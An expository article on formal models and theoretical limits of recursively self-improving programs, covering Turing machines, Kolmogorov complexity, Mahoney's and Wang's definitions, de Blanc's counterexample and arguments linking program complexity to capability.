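# Formal models and theoretical limits of recursively self-improving programs

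## Background on self-rewriting programs and Kolmogorov complexity

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a program writes a better version of itself, and the new version is also better at writing its own successor. In the simplest case, the program runs on a computer with no network connection, sensors or user, has only its own code to work with, and writes a successor that does the same job better. Since the 2000s, several researchers have tried to use proofs to determine how far this process can go. They draw mostly on computability theory, which studies what any program can compute, and the theory of Kolmogorov complexity, which measures how short a description of an object can be. Many of their conclusions are pessimistic.

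The statistician Irving John Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1964), defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The more pessimistic view came later and is known as the "bootstrap fallacy". Hall (2007) reports in *Self-improving AI* that this label is based on decades of learning programs that stalled at a low level.

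Good expected his machine to learn from experience, with an instructor, much as a child does, and he thought it could improve itself further by acquiring new equipment. A proof that an isolated program soon stops improving would therefore refute him only if outside input made no difference. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) lists as an open question whether recursive self-improvement can run in isolation or needs contact with the internet, people or other AI systems.

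### Turing machines and the universal machine

A proof about all programs needs a definition of "program" that is simple enough to reason about. The usual one comes from *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, by Alan Turing (1936). A Turing machine works on a tape of squares, each blank or holding one symbol. It scans one square at a time and is always in one of a finite number of internal states. For each combination of state and scanned symbol, a finite table of rules gives the symbol to write (if any), the move left or right (if any) and the next state.

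Turing's first example machine prints 0 and 1 alternately without end, using four states. In successive states, it prints 0 and moves right, moves right without printing, prints 1 and moves right, then moves right without printing and returns to the first state. Tables of instructions for more useful tasks are longer but work the same way. Turing argued that such tables can carry out any calculation a person could do by fixed rules with pencil and paper, and no programming language in use can compute anything they cannot. The only unrealistic feature is the tape, which never runs out.

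A machine's table of rules is itself a finite text. Turing wrote his tables in a small fixed alphabet and then replaced the letters with digits, so that every machine has a number. The machine that prints alternating 0s and 1s is number 31332531173113353111731113322531111731111335317. Because a machine can be written as text, its description can go on the tape of another machine. Turing used this to construct a universal machine, which can run any program given to it as data. Given a machine's description at the start of its tape, the universal machine looks up the rule that applies at each step and carries it out, and so prints whatever the described machine would have printed. Its own table stays the same throughout. An ordinary computer works in much the same way. Its processor is fixed, and programs sit in memory as strings of bits, just as documents and photographs do.

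On a universal machine, therefore, the same string is data while an editor alters it and code while the machine executes it. This makes self-modification, in which a program changes its own code, whether or not it gets better, somewhat less strange. Suppose a program P₀ overwrites part of its own text and becomes P₁, which later turns itself into P₂. Turing's universal machine only reads the description on its tape, but a modest change to its table would let the described rules overwrite their own description. The changed table is also fixed, so as the tape goes from holding P₀ to P₁ to P₂, the whole history is the work of one unchanging program on its data.

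A limit that holds for every fixed program therefore also holds for every program that rewrites itself. Changing its own code does not let a program compute anything that no fixed program can compute, but it can make the program faster. P₂ may finish in a second a calculation that would have taken P₀ a year.

### The halting problem

No program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose there were a checker that took the text of any program, together with any input, and always reported correctly whether the program would stop on that input. One could then build a program D that takes the text of a program and uses the checker to find out whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. If the report is "stops", D loops forever; if the report is "runs forever", D stops. When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of what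 the checker reports, so the checker is wrong about D and no such checker can exist. Turing proved the closely related result that no machine can determine, for every machine, whether it will go on printing digits forever. Both results rule out only a single procedure that works for all programs. The answer is easy to find for many individual programs, and programs that repeat steps only through loops with a fixed number of rounds always stop.

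### Kolmogorov complexity

The Soviet mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov wanted to measure the information in a single object. The usual theory of information starts from probabilities, and he doubted that it made sense to treat *War and Peace* as a random draw from a set of possible novels. His proposal, in *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information* (1965), was to take the length of the shortest program that produces the object. Ray Solomonoff had published the idea slightly earlier, as Kolmogorov acknowledged in *Logical Basis for Information Theory and Probability Theory* (1968). In symbols,

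K(x) = min { ℓ(p) : U(p) = x },

where U is a fixed universal machine, p is a program written as a string of bits, ℓ(p) is its length, and U(p) = x means that U prints x and stops when it runs p.

To print a string of a million ones, a program needs a loop and the number one million, which takes 20 bits in binary, so on any ordinary machine K is tiny compared with the length of the string. If a string instead records a million coin tosses, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails, there is almost certainly no program much shorter than the string. The best available program amounts to "print the following", with the million digits after it.

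Most strings can't be compressed much because there are too few short programs. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ programs shorter than n − c bits, and each program prints at most one string. Fewer than one string in 2ᶜ can therefore have a program that saves more than c bits. By this count, which *New Applications of the Incompressibility Method* sets out, at least half of all strings of a given length can shrink by no more than one bit, and at least three quarters by no more than two. For a record of a million fair coin tosses, the chance of saving more than 20 bits is below one in a million.

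A high K thus goes with a lack of pattern, not with sophistication or usefulness. The coin tosses are useless, yet they have nearly the highest K possible for a string of their length. An intricate object can also have a low K. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Complexity and Intelligence* gives the example of the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly detailed picture generated by a very simple equation. Any argument from a program's Kolmogorov complexity to its abilities therefore needs a separate reason for connecting the two.

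The value of K depends on the choice of U, though only within limits. Let V be another universal machine. A program for V will also run on U if one puts in front of it an interpreter, a piece of code that makes U behave like V. The interpreter has a fixed length, whatever x is, and the same holds in the other direction. Hence there is a constant c, which depends on U and V but not on x, such that

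|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c.

By the invariance theorem, changing the universal machine changes a string's Kolmogorov complexity K by at most a constant c, which does not depend on the string. Kolmogorov expected reasonable machines to give values that differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. Such a difference is negligible for a novel but large for a short string, and he thought it meaningless to ask how much information 0110 conveys about 1100. If any universal machine is allowed, c can be arbitrarily large, because for any given string, however irregular, one can design a universal machine that prints it from a one-bit program. Statements about K therefore hold up to a constant, and are informative only about quantities much larger than that constant.

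No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity K of every string. Suppose a 10,000-bit program could. A slightly longer program, of perhaps 10,200 bits, could then use it to compute K for each string in order and print the first one whose K is at least a million. But no program shorter than a million bits can print such a string, so the 10,000-bit program cannot exist. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) gives a more general form of this proof, which adapts Berry's paradox. In that paradox, the phrase "the smallest number that no phrase of under twenty words can name" seems to name that number in under twenty words.

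The halting problem is the practical obstacle to computing K(x). One could run every program shorter than the best one found so far and see which of them print x, but some would still be running after any given time, and no general method can determine whether they will ever finish. *Algorithmic information theory* (Hutter, 2007) notes that K can still be approximated from above. A long search finds shorter and shorter programs for x, and the estimate eventually reaches the true value, but in general there is no way to recognise when it has.

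### Running time

K counts only a program's length, so a program that prints x in ten steps ranks the same as an equally long one that needs 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps. This is partly because K measures how much one must specify to identify an object, and slow execution does not lengthen the specification. Leaving out time also makes K depend less on the choice of machine, because an interpreter adds a fixed number of bits to a program's length, but the time it adds grows with the length of the run.

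A drawback of K is that it can be nearly the same in situations that differ greatly in practice. Consider the product of two prime numbers of about 1,000 bits each. Writing the smaller prime next to the product would help someone break a code that depends on the two primes, but it raises K by no more than a small constant, because a short program can recover the prime by trial division. That program would need roughly 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, which no computer could ever perform.

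Kolmogorov was aware of this and called it "one important disadvantage" of his definition. He pointed out that some objects of very small complexity can be restored from short programs only by computations of "a thoroughly unreal duration", and he planned to study a version that limits the permitted difficulty of the computation. Measures of this type, which count or limit running time, go by the general name of resource-bounded complexity. Hutter describes one due to Leonid Levin, which adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program:

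Kt(x) = min { ℓ(p) + log time(p) : U(p) = x }.

With logarithms to base 2, each doubling of the running time adds as much to Kt as one extra bit of program, so the trial division above would add about 1,000 bits. Unlike K, Kt is computable. Logical depth is the time that near-shortest programs need to produce an object. The proofs about self-improvement mostly use plain K, so they don't account for running time.

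### The proposed bounds

The theoretical literature is small. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, places 60 papers in its group on foundations, limits and safety, the smallest group in its collection. The bounds that authors have put forward concern five matters:

- Information: a closed system, meaning one that receives no information after it starts, cannot add more than a little to its own Kolmogorov complexity, and some authors infer that it cannot become much more capable either.
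- Computability: the halting problem remains unsolvable for every version of a program, however many rewrites came before it.
- Verification: a self-improving program needs a verifier, a procedure that checks whether a proposed rewrite is an improvement, and *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) contains a proof that in the fully general case no computable procedure can accept every available improvement and nothing else.
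- Computing time: some problems may require more steps than any physical computer can carry out, and in that case better code would help only up to a point.
- Generality: a rewrite that helps with one class of problems may do harm on another, and under certain assumptions no method does better than any other on average over all possible problems.

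## Types and formal definitions of self-improvement

Writers use "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, notes that writers generally agree it involves feedback, in which more capable systems help make the next systems more capable. Some writers count any such feedback, while others count only feedback above a certain strength. A proof that recursive self-improvement has a limit applies only to the definition its author used.

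### Three levels of change

Yampolskiy sorts software that changes itself into three levels: modification, improvement and recursive improvement.

At the level of modification, a program changes its code but keeps the same algorithm and behavior. Some computer viruses rewrite themselves as they spread so that detection software searching for a known sequence of bytes misses the new copies. Software developers use similar techniques to make a product hard to reverse-engineer.

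A program at the level of improvement, which Yampolskiy also calls weak self-improvement, gets better at its job. His main example is the genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores each one with a fixed formula, and fills the next generation with altered copies of the best. Genetic programming does the same with small programs as the candidates. The procedure that varies and selects the candidates does not itself improve. Yampolskiy expects such systems to find the easy gains early and then slow down. He also places at this level a compiler that optimises its own code until it can make no further gains.

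Recursive improvement, or strong self-improvement, can replace the original algorithm with a completely different one many times. Each new version must also be better than the original at optimising future versions. Yampolskiy adds that a truly recursive system would, in theory, avoid diminishing returns and make larger improvements over time. This does not follow from the rest of the definition. Suppose a program's skill at rewriting programs, on some fixed scale, rises from 1 to 1.5, then to 1.75, then to 1.875, with each gain half the size of the previous one. Every version is better at rewriting than its parent, but none reaches 2.

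In *Analysis of Types of Self-Improving Software*, a conference paper from the same year, Yampolskiy points out that the three levels are nested. Every recursive self-improvement is a self-improvement, and every self-improvement is a self-modification in the general sense. He treats them as separate classes for convenience.

Extra hardware does not count as recursive improvement in this scheme. Almost any program performs better with more memory or a faster processor, but Yampolskiy argues that this does not make it better at improving itself. To qualify, the program would have to engineer a faster type of memory, not buy more of the type it has. The distinction is less clear than he suggests, because a program that searches for rewrites of itself can examine more of them on a faster processor, and may then find better ones.

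If most of the code changes from one generation to the next, it is also not obvious what "self" has stayed the same and improved. Yampolskiy avoids this problem by reading the abbreviation RSI as "recursive source-code improvement". On that reading, the system tries to build a different system that is better at achieving the same goals.

In 2015, Yampolskiy called recursive self-improvement a purely theoretical concept, with no working example known. His conference paper nevertheless credits Jürgen Schmidhuber with the first concrete algorithms for it. Schmidhuber's 1987 diploma thesis used genetic programming to evolve better methods of genetic programming. Later work included neural networks that inspect and change the algorithm that updates their own weights. The two statements are compatible only if recursive self-improvement requires a system not just to apply a method of improvement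 to itself, but also to keep replacing its algorithm.

Newer systems raise the same difficulty. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, start with a short "improver" program that takes another program and a way of scoring it, queries a language model several times for a better version, and returns the one that scores best. They then run the improver on its own code. An improver that gets better at improving programs, including itself, fits Yampolskiy's description of the recursive level. But the language model that proposes the changes stays the same throughout, much like the fixed procedure of a genetic algorithm. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a system that rewrites its own code, so Yampolskiy's remark that no working example was known now at least needs qualifying.

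### Differences among recursive systems

Yampolskiy divides the recursive level further, first by the number of improvements a system can make. In the most trivial case, a system makes only one fundamental improvement. Other systems might make many, and he leaves open whether any could make infinitely many. This distinction matters for interpreting the pessimistic results, because a system could make a very long series of useful rewrites even if the process provably must end.

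Systems also differ in how they find improvements. One method, brute-force search, considers every string of source code up to some length and chooses one that provably improves on the current program. If a provably better program exists within the limit, the search will eventually find it, but there are far too many strings to search in practice. Just 125 characters of ordinary text take up 1,000 bits, and there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of that length.

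Yampolskiy counts the Gödel machine as a variant of this method. In this design by Schmidhuber, a program starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code and the quantity it should maximise. One part of the program searches for proofs by testing proof techniques, and as soon as it finds a proof that a rewrite of the code is useful, the program carries out the rewrite. The rewrite may change any part of the code, including the part that searches for proofs.

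In the engineering approach, the alternative to brute force, a program has enough scientific competence to design and test its replacement as a human programmer would. Yampolskiy considers the field's fundamental open problem to be whether a system can intentionally invent something more capable than itself.

Recursive self-improvement can also be direct or indirect, depending on who makes the changes. In the direct kind, the system makes all the changes itself, while in the indirect kind it works with people or other AI systems. The use of today's software by programmers to write better software is a limited version of the indirect kind, but Yampolskiy hesitates to call this self-improvement because the programmers themselves do not improve. The classification also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Two AI systems that rewrite each other are indirect improvers if one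 counts them separately, but a single direct improver if one counts the pair as one system.

Yampolskiy also lists several yes-or-no properties. One is whether a system is guaranteed never to become less intelligent, even temporarily. Such a guarantee could stop progress altogether, since a program might reach a design that is better than all similar designs and have to pass through worse ones to improve further. Another property is whether some code, such as the encoded goals or the part that checks rewrites, must stay the same in every generation. A third is whether one can pause the process at any point, for any length of time.

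### What a system improves and who checks it

The 2026 survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* uses a different classification for a literature that hardly existed in 2015. It covers 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026, mostly about language models, and divides the technical papers into four categories according to what a system improves.

| Category | What the system improves | Papers |
|---|---|---|
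| Deployment-time self-evolution | Its behaviour in use: it revises its answers, adapts its weights to a query, or edits its own tools, prompts and memory | 393 |
| Training-time self-iteration | Its weights, in a training phase that uses data or rewards it generated itself | 340 |
| Self-evaluation | The judge, test or reward model that determines what counts as better | 318 |
| Automated research | The research process: it proposes hypotheses, runs experiments and discovers algorithms | 139 |

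The remaining papers are theoretical. The survey's second axis is who or what validates an improvement. A person may review each change, an automatic signal may check changes while people audit the outcomes, or, in what the survey calls a closed loop, the system may generate, validate and apply its own changes without human review. Nearly all the papers use automatic checks with human audits.

The survey's main distinction is between bounded self-refinement and open-ended recursive self-improvement. In the bounded kind, a system improves against a fixed external evaluator, and the process converges. In the open-ended kind, the system also changes the criteria for improvement or the mechanisms that produce it, and no external standard stays fixed.

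This line differs from Yampolskiy's. A program might rewrite itself to win more chess games, with a fixed tournament as the test, and become better at rewriting as it goes. It would be recursive under Yampolskiy's scheme but bounded under the survey's, because the tournament never changes. A language model might retrain its own judge, with no human review, and get steadily worse as a result. It would be open-ended under the survey's scheme, but under Yampolskiy's it would only have modified itself, since nothing improved. Yampolskiy's levels depend on results, so a system can't be assigned to one until it is known how its rewrites turned out, whereas the survey's cells depend on how people have set the system up, which is usually clear from its design.

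Yampolskiy's levels presuppose an improvement criterion, the rule by which one version of a program counts as better than another, but do not specify one. The survey takes the criterion as given and does not record whether it is still the right one, or how improvements follow one another. A single system that improves its outputs, then its judge, then its research method appears in three separate cells, as though these were unrelated events. The survey acknowledges both gaps and omits a third axis for continuity for lack of a known measurement. Its counts are also limited because a single annotator did the classification and because they exclude work that AI companies keep private.

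A closed loop in the survey's sense also differs from a closed system. An agent that retrains itself on what it finds on the web, without human review, runs in a closed loop but is not a closed system. Theorems about closed systems therefore do not automatically apply to the systems the survey calls closed.

### Mahoney's definitions

Neither classification is precise enough to prove anything about. The computer scientist Matt Mahoney looked for something more precise in *Is there a model for RSI?* (2008), a message to SL4, a mailing list about the prospect of superhuman intelligence. He asked whether anyone knew of a simulated environment in which agents make themselves more intelligent without an outside test to select them. He knew of no such model, but argued that if recursive self-improvement is possible at all, it should be possible to demonstrate it with simple agents in a simple world.

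One difficulty was finding a measure on which a useless program would not score well. In September 2008, a correspondent on another mailing list proposed measuring efficiency as a system's output minus the resources it uses, divided by those resources. Mahoney replied that a one-line loop printing "paperclip" forever would then count as intelligent, because it produces a lot of text with very few resources.

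A few days later, he announced a draft paper with rigorous definitions and a self-improving program that he himself called "rather trivial". Yampolskiy, in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, sets out the definitions. They build up in five steps:

1. A goal is a function G that assigns a real number to every natural number. One reads a program's output as a natural number n, and G(n) is its score.
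2. P(t) is the output of program P when it receives t as its input and runs for t steps on a fixed universal machine. If P has not halted by then, P(t) is 0. The number t is thus both the input and the time limit.
3. P has goal G at time t if some longer time limit leads to a higher score and no longer time limit leads to a lower one. In symbols, G(P(t′)) > G(P(t)) for some t′ > t, and G(P(t′)) ≥ G(P(t)) for all t′ > t.
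4. An improving sequence is an infinite sequence of programs P₁, P₂, P₃, … in which each program improves on the one before with respect to G.
5. P₁ is a recursively self-improving program if it begins an improving sequence in which every program writes the next one. For this purpose Mahoney allows −1 as a special input that means "write your successor", so the condition is Pᵢ(−1) = Pᵢ₊₁ for every i.

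If P satisfies Mahoney's condition for having a goal from some time onwards, its score never falls and never reaches a maximum. A program that plays a perfect game of draughts can't improve with more time, so in this sense it no longer has the goal of playing draughts well. The score may still have an upper limit that it never reaches, like the sequence 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, which stays below 1.

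What remains is the meaning of "Q improves on P". In Yampolskiy's transcription, both programs must have the goal, there must be a time at which Q scores higher than P, and there must be no time at which Q scores higher than P. These requirements contradict each other, so as printed no program could ever improve on another. The sensible repair is to reverse the inequality in the last requirement and let it apply only to later times. The condition then becomes a reconstruction, not Mahoney's confirmed wording: there is a time t such that

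G(Q(t)) > G(P(t)), and G(Q(t′)) ≥ G(P(t′)) for every t′ > t.

Q improves on P if Q is ahead of P at some point and never falls behind after that. As in any strict ordering, two programs can't each improve on the other, and if Q improves on P and R improves on Q, then R improves on P. The requirement is weak, since Q can be ahead for a single step and tie with P at every later step.

### A trivial program that qualifies

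Let G be the identity, G(n) = n, so that a larger output is always better. Let Pᵢ be a program that contains the number i and two instructions:

- On input t, print t + i.
- On input −1, print this program's own text with i + 1 in place of i.

A program can print its own text without outside help. One standard technique is to store a quoted copy of the instructions and print it twice, once as instructions and once inside quotation marks. Changing i to i + 1 in the printed text is then simple arithmetic.

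The number of steps needed to add two numbers grows only with their number of digits, so the program finishes within t steps for all but small values of t. P₁ prints 1,001 when t is 1,000 and 2,001 when t is 2,000. Its output keeps growing with t, so it has the goal. P₂ prints 1,002 and 2,002 for the same inputs, and its output remains larger than P₁'s as t grows, so it improves on P₁. Each later program improves on the one before it in the same way, and each program writes the next, so P₁ is a recursively self-improving program by Mahoney's definition.

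This is plainly not what Good had in mind. The versions differ only in the number they add, which is bigger in the millionth than in the first. No version is any better at writing successors, because each makes the same edit to the same line. Mahoney's definition allows this because G scores only what a program prints for ordinary inputs, and the quality of the successor counts only through the successor's own score. His definition therefore describes an endless series of ordinary improvements. It lacks the requirement that each version also be better at producing successors, which separates Yampolskiy's recursive level from his weak one.

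More substantial programs can meet the definition too. Reddy (2020), in *Artificial Superintelligence*, repeats the definitions and gives the example of a program that searches for large prime numbers within t steps. It varies its own source code and tests whether the changes lead to larger primes. Any theorem about all programs that meet the definition must hold for both the trivial counter and the prime finder, including the logarithmic bound on Kolmogorov complexity that Mahoney derived from these definitions.

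### Self-rewriting and ordinary programs

Within two days, a participant who signed himself Denis raised a more serious problem. He argued that self-rewriting is an illusion, since a universal machine treats the changing program as data (Denis 2008, *A model of RSI*). His example was the usual program for the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between three pegs. The program's list of pending moves changes constantly and can look like a program that rewrites itself, but the code that manages the list stays the same.

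Mahoney conceded that, under the definitions in his paper, there is no difference between a program that rewrites itself and "a simple program with a goal", meaning one that would produce a higher-scoring output if it had more time.

The counter illustrates how little the rewriting adds. Let F be a program that prints t² on input t and never changes its code. The millionth version of the counter prints t + 1,000,000. When t is 1,000, F prints 1,000,000 and the counter prints 1,001,000. When t is 1,001, F prints 1,002,001 and the counter prints 1,001,001, and F stays ahead for all larger t. F also overtakes every other version, at a smaller or larger t. A fixed one-line program therefore improves on every program in an infinite self-rewriting sequence, by the same criterion that makes the sequence count as self-improving.

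A definition based only on outputs and time limits can't be used to identify self-rewriting, though self-rewriting may still be useful. To single out recursive self-improvement, a definition also needs a condition on how the gains arise or how quickly they come.

Mahoney tried to say what was missing. He wanted the definition to include accumulating knowledge about how to accumulate and use knowledge, writing books on how to write books, and using computers to design faster computers. In each of these, the product helps to make the next one, which does not happen with the counter. But the principle he then stated was different. It was that no outside information may enter after the start, which would exclude machine learning, for example. He ended by asking how to express this as a property of Turing machines.

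Some weeks later, Denis proposed a definition centred on computing time. He suggested solving a problem in full generality by finding the shortest program that specifies the answer, converting it into an equivalent program that runs within the available resources, and running that. Self-improvement then means finding a way to carry out these steps with less time and memory. This definition distinguishes a faster version from a slower one that gives the same answers. But Denis knew that no general method can find shortest programs, and he considered the scheme too general to be useful. He thought progress would come from narrowing the "context", for example by using knowledge about which problems occur in practice.

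### A search with random successors

A later formulation includes the condition, which the counter does not meet. *A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency* (Wang, 2018) starts with a finite set of programs, each of which can generate other programs in the set. A score ranks the programs by their ability to generate good future programs, with lower scores for better ones. The system starts with one program, which generates a candidate. If the candidate has a lower score, it replaces the current program. Otherwise, the current program generates another candidate. This repeats until a stopping condition holds.

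To simplify, Wang then assumes that each program generates candidates at random with fixed probabilities, whatever happened earlier. This makes the process a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the present one.

His example has four programs, with p₁ as the target. The middle columns of the table give the probability that each program generates each of the four, including itself.

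| Current program | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | Average steps to reach p₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₁ | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| p₂ | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.33 |
| p₃ | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.67 |
| p₄ | 0 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.42 | 3.06 |

Suppose the process starts from p₃. If p₃ generates p₄, the system discards p₄ because it has a worse score. If p₃ next generates p₂, p₂ becomes the current program. The search ends when p₂ generates p₁.

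The scores in this example are the average numbers of steps in the last column. Their definition is circular, because the number of steps a program needs to reach the target depends on which candidates the system accepts along the way, and that depends on the scores. Wang avoids this by working outwards from the target. He gives p₁ a score of 0 and provisionally treats all other scores as infinite, so the system would at first accept only p₁. Under that rule, p₂ needs 1/0.75 = 1.33 steps on average, p₃ needs 4, and p₄ would never reach the target. The smallest of these values becomes final, so p₂ has a score of 1.33. Now p₃ can also make progress by generating p₂, which lowers its average from 4 to 2.67. This score becomes final next, followed by the score of p₄.

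Wang proves that this procedure always gives consistent scores, in the sense that a program with a worse score really does take longer on average to reach the target. Suppose that a program whose score is not yet final has an estimated average of E steps, and that its probability of generating some program with a final score is b. Another program then receives the final score s, and the first program generates it with probability q. The new estimate is

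(bE + qs) / (b + q),

which is a weighted average of E and s. For p₃ this gives (0.25 × 4 + 0.25 × 1.33) / 0.5 = 2.67. The procedure always finalises the smallest estimate first, so E is at least s, and the new estimate can't fall below s. Programs therefore receive their scores in order from best to worst, and no later step upsets an earlier score.

A program's score reflects how well its successors generate the target, which Mahoney's definition doesn't capture. p₄ can't generate the target at all, but it scores only slightly worse than p₃ because it often generates p₂, which is good at generating the target. The set is finite and every replacement must improve the score, so the process must end. Mahoney requires an infinite sequence of improvements, so no system can satisfy both definitions.

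Wang's claim about speed rests on simulation alone. He created sets of programs that doubled in size from 2 to 2²⁰, or about a million. The first program in each set generated every program in the set with equal probability. Each of the others generated only 10 to 100 randomly chosen programs, with random weights. Over ten repetitions at each size, the average number of steps from the first program to the target grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of programs, with a straight-line fit accounting for 98.3 per cent of the variation. Finding the target in the largest set by picking programs at random would take about a million attempts on average. All 100 further runs on one set of that size reached the target.

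The random construction probably accounts for part of this success. Each simulated program has successors scattered across the whole set, so a few good steps can lead almost anywhere. A small edit to a real program usually produces a similar program, and small edits may be unable to reach whole regions of better programs. The fixed probabilities also limit the model, because a program that has generated the same bad candidate a hundred times is just as likely to generate it again.

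The count of steps leaves out the largest computation, which is working out all the scores before a run can begin. This requires knowing the target and the probabilities of every program in the set, and Wang acknowledges that it takes longer than going through every program to find the best one. The search is fast only because the scores already contain the answer, and his result does not show that a system could find the answer quickly without them.

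Wang suggests instead giving each program a design task with a testable result and using its performance as the score, which would take less computation. These scores would no longer be guaranteed to be consistent, and he leaves open how the process would behave if they were biased, noisy or inconsistent.

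## The argument that a program cannot add to its own Kolmogorov complexity

Mahoney's definitions allow an endless series of improvements, but he also derived a limit on how much information such a series can add. The limit follows because a computation can't produce an output with much higher Kolmogorov complexity than the program and data it started from.

### The bound on a program's output

Suppose a program f turns an input x into an output y. One way to print y is to write down the shortest program that prints the text of f, add the shortest program that prints x, and put in front of them a piece of code that runs both, applies f to x and prints the result. The total length is K(f) + K(x) + c bits, where c is the length of the connecting code. The shortest program for y may be shorter than this, but it can't be longer, so

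K(y) ≤ K(f) + K(x) + c.

The constant c is the same for every f and x. (The connecting code also has to find where one program ends and the next begins. This costs nothing extra if every program marks its own end, and otherwise costs a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of the length.)

If a program P receives no input and prints a successor Q, the input term disappears and K(Q) ≤ K(P) + c. If P is ten million bits long and incompressible, and the connecting code takes 100 bits, then P can't print any program with a complexity above 10,000,100 bits, even if its output is a trillion bits long. Q can be much less complex than P, however, since a long program can easily print a short one.

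### De Blanc's copier

The bound is often stated without the constant c, which makes it false. In his 2008 message to the SL4 list, Mahoney listed among the arguments against recursive self-improvement the claim that "a Turing machine cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity" (algorithmic complexity is another name for Kolmogorov complexity). Yampolskiy repeated the claim in 2015.

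Peter de Blanc, another participant on the list, gave a counterexample within about a week, which McCabe (2008) quotes in full in *Re: Is there a model for RSI?*. De Blanc described a machine that has a model number in its memory and outputs a copy of itself with that number increased by one. Machine 1 outputs machine 2, machine 2 outputs machine 3, and so on, producing an infinite set of different machines.

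Let k be the complexity of machine 1. Only finitely many machines have a complexity of k or less, so some machine in the series must have a complexity above k. Let machine N be the first such machine. Machine N − 1 has a complexity of at most k and outputs machine N, so it outputs a machine more complex than itself.

This is consistent with the bound, which allows each step to add up to c bits. It might seem that these small additions could accumulate. With c at 100 bits, a million steps would add 100 million bits. But a description of the nth version doesn't need a record of every step. It needs only the first version, the number n, and an instruction to run the series that far:

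K(Pₙ) ≤ K(P₁) + K(n) + c.

Writing the number of generations, n, in binary takes about log₂ n bits, plus some overhead to mark where the number ends. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, uses a code that takes at most log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n + 1 bits in total. A million generations take about 20 bits for the number and 10 for the overhead, and a billion take about 41 in total. A program that had rewritten itself a billion times a second since the Big Bang would have added about 100 bits, roughly the size of 13 characters of ordinary text.

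These figures are upper limits, and K(n) does not rise steadily with n. The number 1,000,000 has a very short description as a power of ten, so the millionth version may well be less complex than many earlier versions.

De Blanc's copier comes close to the limit. Machine n stores its model number in memory, so it must be at least about as complex as the number n, and most numbers have no description much shorter than their binary digits. Although the machines only copy themselves, their complexity therefore grows without end, roughly as log n.

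Mahoney's own result has the same logarithmic form. As Yampolskiy reports it, the complexity of the nth version is at most O(log n), and he takes this to imply that very little knowledge gain would be possible in practice. The O notation omits constants, including K(P₁). If the first version contains the text of a large library, it already has billions of bits. The theorem limits how much later versions can add to those bits but does not limit what they can do with them.

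### From complexity to capability

To get from this theorem to a pessimistic conclusion, one needs further premises:

1. The complexity of the nth version exceeds that of the first by at most about log n bits.
2. The system is closed.
3. A more capable program must have a higher Kolmogorov complexity.
4. Therefore a self-improving program can become only slightly more capable.

The logarithmic bound is a theorem, and Mahoney's statement of the problem rules out outside information. The weak point is the supposed link between capability and complexity, which, as worded above, does not imply the conclusion. If a more capable program needs only some additional complexity, 30 extra bits could accompany an enormous gain. The argument needs the stronger premise that every large gain in capability requires many additional bits.

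Mahoney's list does not state this link, but a later version of the argument, by the Twitter user @atroyn, does. The post *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* quotes most of it. @atroyn defines intelligence as the ability to make correct predictions about the world from the available information. On this view, a more intelligent program predicts more of the world more accurately, so it must express more of the world's complexity and be more complex itself. Recursive self-improvement would need a program p₁, with complexity k₁, to output a better predictor p₂ with a higher complexity k₂, which @atroyn says is impossible.

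To support the link, @atroyn argues that no program simpler than p₁ could predict equally well, because k₁ was supposed to be the minimal expression of intelligence at that level. But k₁ is only the length of the shortest program equivalent to p₁. Another program might make different predictions, be right just as often, and be much shorter.

One commenter on the post suggested a more charitable reading, in which p₁ is the shortest program whose prediction error is at most some value x. Any program with a smaller error also has an error of at most x, so it can't be shorter than p₁. If it is longer by more than the constant c, p₁ can't output it. But the argument then covers only programs that are already as short as possible for their level of ability, and another commenter thought it unlikely that a first version written by people would be one of them. A program of ten million bits that predicts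 no better than the best program of one million bits can replace itself with any better program it can find between those sizes, without coming near the bound.

Even the shortest program at a given level of ability might improve itself in the ordinary sense, by writing a series of better predictors while it runs and using the last one to make its prediction. Under Kolmogorov complexity, this whole process is a single program with a single level of ability. The measure also does not depend on running time, so a successor that gives the same answers a thousand times faster does not count as a gain.

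### Random bits and small programs

Eliezer Yudkowsky disputes the link between capability and complexity in *Complexity and Intelligence*. He accepts that a closed system can't raise its own Kolmogorov complexity, which is true apart from the small logarithmic term. His example is a program that simulates the evolution of 10⁴⁴ organisms, one estimate of the number that have ever lived on Earth, and prints the best competitor after a fixed number of generations. The winner may have very intricate organs, but its Kolmogorov complexity is no greater than that of the program.

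The quickest way to increase the complexity is to make random changes to the simulation from outside. After a few million of them, a full description of the organisms would have to list the changes, so the complexity would rise sharply, even though random changes are far more likely to damage an organism than to help it. Changes made for a purpose would raise the complexity less, because a description could state the purpose instead of listing the changes.

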